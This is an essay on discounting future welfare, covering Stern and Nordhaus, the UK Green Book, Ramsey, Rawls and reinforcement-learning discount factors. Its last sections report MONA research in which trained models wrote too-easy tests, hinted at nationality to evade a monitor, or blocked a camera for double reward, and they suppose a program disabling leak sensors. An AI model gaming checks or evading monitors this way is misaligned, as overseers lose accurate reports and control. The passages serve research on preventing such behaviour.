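In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reported to the British government on climate change and recommended large, early cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2007 that cuts should start modestly and increase over time. Much of the harm from emissions comes many decades later, so their conclusions depended heavily on how they discounted it. Stern discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year, which gives welfare a century away about 90% of the weight of present welfare. Nordhaus used 1.5%, which gives it about 23%.

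Stern thought a pure preference for earlier people was wrong, and he included the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity would die out. Nordhaus wanted the formula to give a rate close to the return investors actually get. That return matters because if a pound invested elsewhere would do more for later generations than a pound spent on cutting emissions, we should invest it elsewhere. But this helps later generations only if somebody does set the money aside for them. The return also measures what a sacrifice will buy, not how much the beneficiaries' welfare should count, and people who aren't born yet take no part in the markets that determine the return.

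The two men also disagreed about e, which Stern put at 1 and Nordhaus at 2. The table gives the present value of £1 million of damage in a hundred years, assuming both expect consumption to grow by 2% a year.

| | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **d = 0.1%** | £125,000 (Stern) | £18,000 |
| **d = 1.5%** | £32,000 | £4,700 (Nordhaus) |

Raising the pure rate divides the value by about four, and raising e divides it by about seven. So on these assumptions the pure rate, which gets most of the philosophical attention, explains the smaller part of the gap. A high e reflects a strong preference for helping poorer people, who in this example are the ones alive now, and not a bias against the future. Anyone who uses a high e to justify modest cuts should also favour giving a lot more to the poor today.

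### Official practice in Britain

HM Treasury, in its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, tells officials to use a discount rate of 3.5% for short-term proposals. Freeman and Groom (2026) explain in their Treasury-commissioned *Green Book Discount Rate Review* that this consists of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. At a pure rate of 0.5%, welfare a century away counts about 61% as much as welfare today.

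Freeman and Groom held panels with academic experts and surveyed a wide range of other people with an interest in the discount rate. Most respondents wanted a rate based on social welfare rather than on market returns, and they strongly favoured rates that decline for more distant benefits. For pure time preference, the review treats only 0 and 0.5% as plausible. It keeps 0.5%, citing the best available evidence and expert opinion, though it acknowledges that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce. This is a rather weak basis for giving people's welfare 39% less weight if they live a century from now. The research centre CETEx had urged the review to choose zero.

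Most philosophers would side with CETEx. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, quotes Toby Ord's remark that philosophers are "nearly unanimous in rejecting" a positive pure discount rate for society.

The review recommends a rate of 3%. Its version of the formula gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%, where the last term allows for rare disasters that would leave people much poorer and so make an extra pound more valuable to them. The review rounds this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, its survey and other countries' guidelines. It then adds 1% because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy. The Treasury has since said it will cut the rate to 3%, according to WDEZ, with full details to follow at the budget on 28 October.

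Officials also test very long-term projects with a pure rate of zero. Freeman and Groom want to replace this test with a report of the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. That would make the issue visible, but the official value of a project would still give more weight to earlier people's welfare.

### Extinction and the burden of saving

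The possibility of extinction is a reason to discount future benefits, but not a reason for pure time preference. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century, a neutral planner gives benefits a century from now 90% of their weight, just as he would for any other benefit with a 10% chance of never arriving. To justify Nordhaus's 1.5% rate this way, one would have to believe that humanity had a 77% chance of extinction within the century. Lesser disasters can be a reason to give future benefits more weight, as the review's allowance for them shows, because the survivors would need help more than we do.

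A neutral planner may also require people alive now to save too much. Ramsey showed that under the best plan, the amount saved times the value of an extra pound of spending equals the gap between present welfare and "bliss", the highest level that a nation can reach or approach. In his example, a family has £500 a year. If it spends £200, its welfare is 3 on a scale where bliss is 8, so the gap is 5. An extra pound of spending is then worth about 1/60 of a unit of welfare, and £300 × 1/60 is also 5. The family should therefore save £300, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

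A positive pure rate reduces the burden, but so does a higher e. In the simplest version of Ramsey's model, where all income comes from capital with a fixed return r, the best share of income to save is (1 − d/r)/e. With a 5% return, the results are:

| Pure rate | e | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 35% |
| 0 | 3 | 33% |

Rawls grants that a utilitarian may get more acceptable results by discounting later people's welfare. But he thinks this only moderates the consequences of a mistaken principle, since time preference "has no intrinsic ethical appeal". On his own theory, each generation must do its fair share to establish just institutions, and once these are secure, nobody has to save merely to make later people richer.

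He seems to be right that the date isn't what bothers us. We object to Ramsey's plan because poor people make large sacrifices for richer ones. If the later generation were poorer, a pure time preference would make its position worse.

### Endless futures

Some economists have defended discounting on mathematical grounds. If the future never ends, a world in which every generation gets 1 unit of welfare and a world in which every generation gets 2 both have infinite totals, so a planner who only adds up welfare can't say that the second is better. Discounting future welfare at any positive rate makes both totals finite and puts them in the right order.

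Ramsey avoided infinite totals without discounting future welfare. He added up the amounts by which welfare falls short of bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest sum. This works if a nation can reach bliss or approach it fast enough. A more general method is to compare the totals up to each date and prefer the world that eventually stays ahead. But sometimes neither world stays ahead. Suppose one world's generations get 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while the other's get 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The first world is ahead by 1 after the first generation and behind by 1 after the second, and it keeps alternating like this forever.

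Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that any ranking of endless futures that meets certain natural-looking conditions must show some impatience. One of them is that if two futures begin alike, removing the shared first period doesn't change which is better. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking can do all of the following:

- treat two futures as equally good if they differ only in that two generations have swapped places;
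- prefer one future to another if it is better for some generation and worse for none;
- avoid sudden jumps, so that very small changes in every generation's welfare can't overturn a clear preference.

A defender of neutrality has to give something up, and the third condition is probably the easiest to do without. They could instead accept that some pairs of endless futures cannot be ranked. Either choice is inconvenient for a planner, but it is hard to see why that should make a child's pain matter less because she is born later.

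The proofs also don't support any particular rate. A pure rate of a millionth of 1% would give finite totals as long as welfare doesn't grow too fast, and it would hardly affect a decision about the next thousand years. A steady risk of extinction also makes the expected total finite, without any pure time preference, provided there is a limit to how much welfare a year can contain. If the risk is 0.1% a year, for example, humanity can expect to last about a thousand years. But the expected total can still be infinite if the risk falls towards zero quickly enough.

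### Special obligations to people nearer in time

Lloyd defends discounting on moral grounds. He describes a woman who will spend her life in a bunker and can stop only one of two missiles. The smaller will kill 5,000 people five days from now, and the larger will kill 6,000 people in another town seventy years from now. Many people Lloyd asked thought she should stop the smaller missile, and he concludes that nearness in time strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives.

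Ramsey would blame this discounting on a failure of imagination. Lloyd replies that if the two towns are alike, it should be no harder to picture 6,000 strangers in seventy years than 5,000 strangers now. He also cites a study in which people who were more impatient about their own rewards were less inclined to discount when asked about public policy, which suggests that the two kinds of discounting have different causes.

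Surveys of the public are less clear. In one by Shane Frederick, 64% of people said that a death from pollution in a hundred years was as bad as one next year. Yet when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Lloyd says these answers are compatible, because two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent one of them. Frederick suspected that the question hinted at the answer, and that people doubted whether the distant lives would be saved.

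The bunker case supports only a small discount. Any yearly rate above about 0.26% favours the 5,000, so someone who shares the intuition needn't accept Nordhaus's rate or even the Treasury's.

Lloyd compares nearness in time to friendship or nationality, which many philosophers think create special obligations. At any moment there is a set of future events that a person could still influence. The woman shares almost all of this set with the people of the first town, who face the smaller missile, but seventy years of those events will already be past for the people of the second town. Lloyd thinks that sharing this "region of moral concern" gives the woman a stronger duty to the first town.

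Lloyd's account answers Gregory Kavka's well-known criticism that if a person's place in space doesn't affect how much help he deserves, his place in time shouldn't either. Lloyd points out that two people who need saving at the same moment have regions that overlap equally with the rescuer's, wherever they are, so his theory doesn't imply that we may neglect people far away. But it is hard to believe that the overlap matters much. Friends share affection and a history, but the woman has never met anyone in either town. And if the future is very long, seventy years is a tiny part of it, so her region overlaps almost completely with the second town's too. Lloyd admits he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap.

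At a constant discount of 1.5% a year, one death today would outweigh a billion deaths about 1,400 years from now, which Lloyd finds extremely implausible. He accepts that the weight given to future people's welfare must level off above zero, because we also have a general duty to save anyone. A person's duties may then change as a future date approaches, but Lloyd compares this to the way a man's duties change when his wife dies and he remarries.

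Lloyd summarises a defence of discounting by Andreas Mogensen, who thinks policymakers should discount the future in decisions that concern humanity as a whole because we have a stronger duty to care for our closer kin than for our remoter descendants. Like Parfit's discount for weaker connectedness, this discount is based on something that merely correlates with time. Kinship may well explain why we should spend more on our children than on our great-great-grandchildren.

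Neither defence helps the council much, because it is poisoning later people's water, not just failing to help them. I may rescue my friend before a stranger, but that doesn't entitle me to dump my friend's waste in the stranger's well. Lloyd recognises that avoiding harm is a separate duty, and says that most people who share his view would discount it too, some of them more steeply than the duty to help. They then have to explain why killing someone is easier to justify if the victim is born later.

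### Whether voters may discount

A government might reply that it only does what its citizens want. If voters prefer lower taxes now to clean water in 2126, it may seem undemocratic for officials to overrule them.

Rawls agrees that a democratic government can't override the electorate's decision about how much to save. But the electorate's right to decide doesn't make its decision just. He supports democracy because he thinks it is more likely than other systems to produce just laws, though voters can still make serious mistakes. In his view, their preference for the present "deserves no special respect", and is more open to question because the people it harms are absent. A citizen may therefore refuse to comply if the injustice is grave enough, and an official may even try to circumvent the policy.

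The argument from democracy also can't help a voter decide how much she owes to people in 2126. Telling her that the government will do whatever she and her neighbours prefer doesn't answer that question.

### What near bias implies about strangers alive now

Sung argues that, beyond some point in his future, a near-biased person should care less about his own welfare than about strangers' present welfare, and she applies this argument to charity. When comfortable people give, they usually save less rather than give up present pleasures such as the cinema, so giving reduces their welfare in old age, which they already discount. About $100 buys six to eight weeks of therapeutic food for a child with severe malnutrition, and Sung doubts that it is permissible for a comfortable person to keep that money for a more luxurious retirement.

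Someone may say that he is never required to give a stranger so much weight. Sung replies that his bias toward the present still narrows the gap between the weight he gives his own future welfare and the weight he gives a stranger's present welfare. Suppose he gives a stranger's present welfare a tenth of the weight of his own, and his own welfare in thirty years half its present weight. He may refuse to give up 1 unit today to bring a stranger 6, because he values the stranger's gain at only 0.6. But if the unit would come out of his welfare in thirty years, he values it at 0.5, so he should give it up.

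An economist would object that a person who saves sensibly by his own standards has already taken into account how much he discounts the future. He therefore values his last $100 of savings as much as his last $100 of spending, so giving away the savings is no smaller a sacrifice. Sung answers that many people save more than their discount rate justifies because others expect them to. This is probably true of some people, but her conclusion then depends on how badly they plan.

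Her argument doesn't require near bias to be rational. If it is irrational, she thinks we should either give it up or be more willing to sacrifice our later welfare for other people. Oddly, a man could then escape the extra demand by learning to care more about his own retirement, while the spender, who doesn't care about his retirement at all, has no savings to give.

Sung also thinks we should favour other people's near future, because proper concern for them involves adopting their preferences, and most people would rather have relief now than later. Even if that is right, it doesn't support discounting the welfare of later generations. The people who will drink the town's water don't prefer relief in our century to relief in theirs, and their pain will be present to them when they fall ill.

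## How a planning system should weigh distant consequences

The council that buries its waste in cheap drums could let a computer program make the decision. The program would need a number for how much a leak in a hundred years counts today, and someone would have to choose that number, even if only by accepting the default.

### How a planner adds up rewards

Many artificial planners rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its choices to get more of them. It scores a plan by adding up the rewards, with a weight that shrinks at each step:

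score = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward after t steps and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting again, with rewards in place of welfare.

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Engineers call this an effective horizon of about 100 steps, although the weights decline gradually and the hundredth step still has 37% of full weight. A reward of 1,000 arriving 500 steps away counts for about 6.6, so the planner would choose a reward of 7 now instead. With a factor of 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps and the same reward counts for about 606.

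The effect of a discount factor depends on how long each time step is. Suppose the cheap drums save 10 units of welfare now but lose 1,000 units when they leak in a hundred years, and the planner uses a factor of 0.99. With yearly steps, the leak counts for about 366 units and the planner rejects the drums. With monthly steps, it counts for about 0.006 units and the planner buys them. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, warns of this sensitivity and adds that raising the factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless reward by more than 10%. A planner that works in daily steps needs a factor of about 0.99992 to discount at 3% a year.

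### Why planners discount

Engineers have several reasons for choosing a discount factor below 1, and most of them have nothing to do with pure time preference. One is that, without such a factor, an agent that may never die could have an infinite total reward, a case Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider in *Time Consistent Discounting*. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives the agent a fixed lifetime instead. The agent counts every reward equally up to its last step and ignores everything afterwards, including the effects on people who drink the water one step later.

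A lower discount factor can also make learning easier. A program with little experience has poor estimates of what its actions lead to many steps later, and it may base its plans on chance patterns in its training data. Discounting gives those estimates less influence. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the factor as a regulariser, the statistical term for something that limits this kind of error. But an engineer can train a program with a low factor and still judge the finished program by its undiscounted results.

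A planner might also discount later outcomes because the task could end before they occur. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a discount factor of 0.99 suits an agent with a constant hazard rate of 1% per step. If the planner's model of the world already includes this risk, including it in the discount factor too counts it twice. A game offers no more points once it stops, but the drums will still leak if the council replaces its program after ten years, so the program's own chance of shutdown is no reason to discount the harm.

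If none of these reasons applies, a discount factor below 1 expresses a real preference for having rewards sooner. Lattimore and Hutter describe a proposal to drop the factor and put any such preference, along with the risks of delay, into the description of the environment and its rewards. They find this elegant, but note that a separate factor lets the designer explicitly adjust how short-sighted the agent is. The proposal would help the council because nobody could favour earlier people without writing that preference into the rewards.

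### Haste without discounting

A planning system may look impatient even if it doesn't discount the future. For example, a chess program may aim only to win, so that a win in fifty moves counts as much as a win in five. It may still promote a pawn too early because its search stops before it reaches a better line of play in which the pawn waits. On a faster computer, it would search further and might choose a different move. A program that discounted wins by 10% per move would still favor quick wins, however fast the computer was.

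An agent can also act hastily because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. Suppose a man plays the board game go in a coffee shop and starts a new game whenever one ends. If he plays slowly, a game takes 60 minutes and he wins 70% of the time. If he plays quickly, it takes 20 minutes and he wins 60% of the time.

| | Slow games | Quick games |
|---|---|---|
| Games an hour | 1 | 3 |
| Wins an hour | 0.7 | 1.8 |
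| Wins minus losses an hour | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The player should play quickly, whether or not he minds losing, because one slow game takes up the time of three quick ones. Someone who saw him accept worse odds for a faster result might think he discounted the future, but he can give a win next year the same weight as a win today.

### Average reward

Comparing the two styles by their hourly results is an example of the average-reward criterion, the main alternative to discounting for tasks that never end. The planner averages the undiscounted rewards of the first n steps and prefers the plan whose average is higher as n grows without limit, so no date has special weight.

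The drawback of the average-reward criterion is that finite gains and losses don't affect the long-run average. Suppose the go player gains 1 unit for a win and loses 1 for a defeat. He can pay 50 units for a week of lessons. He can't play at the coffee shop that week, but afterwards he will win 1% of the games he would otherwise have lost. Under the average-reward criterion he should take the lessons, because they permanently raise his average, while the fee and the missed week of play don't affect it. The same is true of a second week of lessons and a third, so he never has a reason to stop taking lessons and start playing.

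With discounting, the problem has an answer. If he plays quick games for 40 hours a week, he gives up 74 units for the first week of lessons, including the 24 he would otherwise have won, and that week of lessons then brings him 0.96 units a week.

| Weekly discount factor | Weeks of lessons he should take |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 182 |

These answers are very different, and no amount of skill at go would help him choose which factor to use. He also wouldn't need a factor if he knew how long he had left. A temporally neutral player should take the first week of lessons if he will have at least 78 weeks of play afterwards.

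The same drawback is alarming when the rewards stand for welfare. A century of misery followed by endless comfort has the same average as endless comfort from the start. The average-reward planner therefore gives no weight to anyone who lives in that century, even though it doesn't favour earlier people over later ones. Sidgwick's neutral person, by contrast, would count every year of that misery.

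### What decision theory requires

Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind when weights depend on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter extend his result to agents whose weights may change as they age. They prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its later weights are proportional to its original ones. A fixed lifetime meets this condition, but a constant horizon, which always covers the same number of steps ahead, does not.

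Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a constant horizon leads an agent to do badly. At each step the agent can either collect a single reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on, approaching 1. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one waits, planning to collect 2/3. At the next step, 3/4 is within its horizon, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 waits two steps and takes 3/4. Programs that search a game to a fixed depth also have a constant horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in practice, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

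An agent that doesn't discount has no best time to stop here, because waiting one more step always brings a little more reward. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this problem by considering undiscounted agents only in environments where the rewards still to come eventually dwindle to nothing. In other environments, such an agent may have to settle for a plan that is good enough, such as collecting 0.99 after 98 steps.

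Pitis asks whether rationality requires a constant discount factor, and concludes that it doesn't. He starts with four axioms from expected-utility theory and adds three about planning:

- The agent is indifferent between two policies that would lead to exactly the same course of events.
- Its ranking of plans for what to do after an action is the same before and after it takes the action.
- If it follows a policy for n steps and then switches to another, the value of doing so approaches the value of the first policy as n grows.

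From these he derives a rule for valuing an action:

value = immediate reward + Γ × expected value of what follows

Γ acts as the discount factor, but it can vary with the situation and the action. It can even exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less. Pitis describes his last axiom as a mild form of impatience, so someone who thinks an endless future should never matter less as it gets more distant can reject it.

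Pitis also describes preferences that no constant discount factor can represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis gives the high path a value of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and assigns values to several routes that include jumps. If we fit rewards to the best routes with a constant factor of 0.9, staying on the high path has a value of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that a constant factor can always reproduce the value of the best plan. But a planner with limited computing power may never find the best plan, and it could then choose the worse of two imperfect ones. *AdaGamma* (2026) is an attempt to apply discounting that varies with the situation.

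### Who chooses the factor

Suppose two planning programs have equally good models of how drums corrode, and both predict the same leak and the same number of illnesses. If one uses a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and the other a factor of 1, the first may buy the drums when the second may not. More computing power won't resolve the disagreement, because it only helps each program find plans that score better by its own factor. Buchanan and Foster (2026) make the same point about risk in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. When ends conflict, they argue, analysis can't settle the trade-off, and a person who delegates the decision also delegates the choice between the ends.

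A Humean will find this unsurprising, since he thinks the same is true of people. Foot and Nagel would say that a planner with no concern for distant pain leaves out a reason, however clever it is. But they can't expect more planning to reveal the omission, so on their view too, a person has to put the reason in.

What the designer should put in depends on whose welfare the rewards represent. If the program manages one client's savings, the question is about prudence. If that client is the spender, the instrumental version of the present-aim theory implies that the program should help him spend everything. Brink would have it give equal weight to every part of his life, after allowing for the chance that he dies early, and Viganò would have it protect at least the necessities he will need at seventy. A designer who builds in Brink's or Viganò's answer without telling the client is overruling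 him, and needs to defend paternalism as well as a theory of prudence.

If the program works for the town, nobody compensates the people who drink the water, and the choice of discount factor becomes a question of justice. An engineer may choose a yearly factor of 0.99 only because it speeds up learning, but if the program then uses that factor to make real decisions, it gives people a century away 37% of the weight it gives people today. Ramsey and Rawls would object to this whatever the engineer's reason.

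Pitis compares the designer's position to Rawls's veil of ignorance, because the designer may not know which history the agent's internal state will correspond to. But Pitis uses the veil only to make different situations comparable. The designer still knows which generation he belongs to, so the veil does not stop him from favouring it.

A factor of 1 wouldn't guarantee justice either. A planner that only adds up welfare would poison a few people in 2126 if that saved enough money for everybody else. If the council thinks it has no right to do this, it has to rule out such plans directly.

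### Time preferences in language models

Language models don't usually apply an explicit discount factor when giving advice, but researchers have tried to infer one from their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, for example, the model gave money at that delay half the weight of money now.

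The results for GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger. Because a hyperbola falls slowly at long delays, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The shape of a curve doesn't determine how steep it is, and a hyperbola can fall very fast in the first few months. The choices were also about money, which a temporally neutral person has good reason to want early. And the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which used sums of up to about $85, most models' choices didn't fit any normal pattern of discounting as the delay and the size of the reward varied.

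Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave small models a standard questionnaire designed for people and found that they discounted future rewards three to eight times less steeply than human controls. At the human rate, $100 in a hundred days is worth about $43 now, and at the models' rates at least $67. But when the models reasoned in writing before answering, a 4-billion-parameter model became more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter one became more patient.

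A second test suggests that we shouldn't read much into the smaller model's patient answers. The researchers offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and said the money had to arrive within a set period of between one and five years. Only the first option met the deadline, but the model chose the other about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Among the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The others may have given patient answers without weighing the delay at all.

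Instructions can change these answers. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt told them to favour the future. The models adapted only partly to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed their small model's choices by adding a pattern of activity to its middle layers. At the best setting, this made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher, but adding the pattern more strongly degraded the model's writing.

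Even stable answers may not predict what a model does when it acts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices between outcomes such as policies and countries. The rankings predicted further choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy on average, but the paper reports a gap between such preferences and behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers on standard preference tests with their play in three games where private gain conflicts with the common good. The tests didn't consistently predict the play, although a description fitted to one game helped predict play in the others.

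Abels and colleagues also estimate separately how much a model discounts later consequences and how often it looks only one step ahead. Separate estimates help designers choose the right correction. If a model overfishes a shared lake because it gives next year's fish little weight, its designers need to raise that weight. If the model didn't predict that the fish would run out, raising the weight wouldn't help.

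These results give a council little reason to leave the discount factor to a model's training. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so the choice of supplier would affect the decision. They also trained a model to adopt a risk attitude they had chosen, and its choices closely matched that target. Designers may be able to do the same with a discount factor, once someone has chosen its value.

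### Training with a short horizon

A far-sighted planner has more time to exploit any difference between its rewards and what its designers want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to prevent such exploitation. The program learns to maximise only the reward for its next step, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The program can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

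Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its measured score rose while its code got worse. With MONA it scored lower by its own tests and did much better on independent ones.
- A language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, which the researchers had made a perfect guide to the right answer. Under ordinary training the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA its decisions didn't depend on nationality.
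- A simulated robot had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. A planner with a long enough horizon used one box to block the camera and then collected the reward twice. With a one-step horizon it pushed in a single box.

The tests were small. The first two had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, and the third used a toy grid. The method also doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as flattering a user. It may reduce performance, because overseers won't approve a brilliant plan that they can't understand. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of that time this way, because their risks were still limited.

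The overseer has to judge a step before seeing its results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on how a fixed copy of the decision-maker would respond to each summary, the model went back to hinting at nationality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the result with the boxes and has begun to test approval that a program learns. The same danger arises there if the approval comes to depend on outcomes.

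Training a planning system on a short horizon doesn't have to mean neglecting people in 2126. An ordinary planner uses one discount factor to set both how far ahead it pursues rewards and how much later welfare counts. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) separates the two. The program's own discount factor can be 0 while the overseer gives full weight to a leak in a hundred years and refuses to approve the drums. The factor is set to 0 for safety, not because present welfare matters more.

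But the overseer can refuse only if he foresees the leak. If nobody at the council knows that the drums corrode, a far-sighted program with a good model of chemistry might discover this and reject them. The same program might also discover that it could score better by disabling the sensors that detect leaks. Which danger is worse depends mainly on how much we can trust the reward. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, long-range planning is fairly safe. A town's welfare is much harder to measure, and the program may be able to interfere with the measurements, so the case for a short horizon and a far-sighted overseer is stronger. The council would then have to find overseers who count later people's welfare in full, since a program that learns from their approval will also learn any near bias they have.
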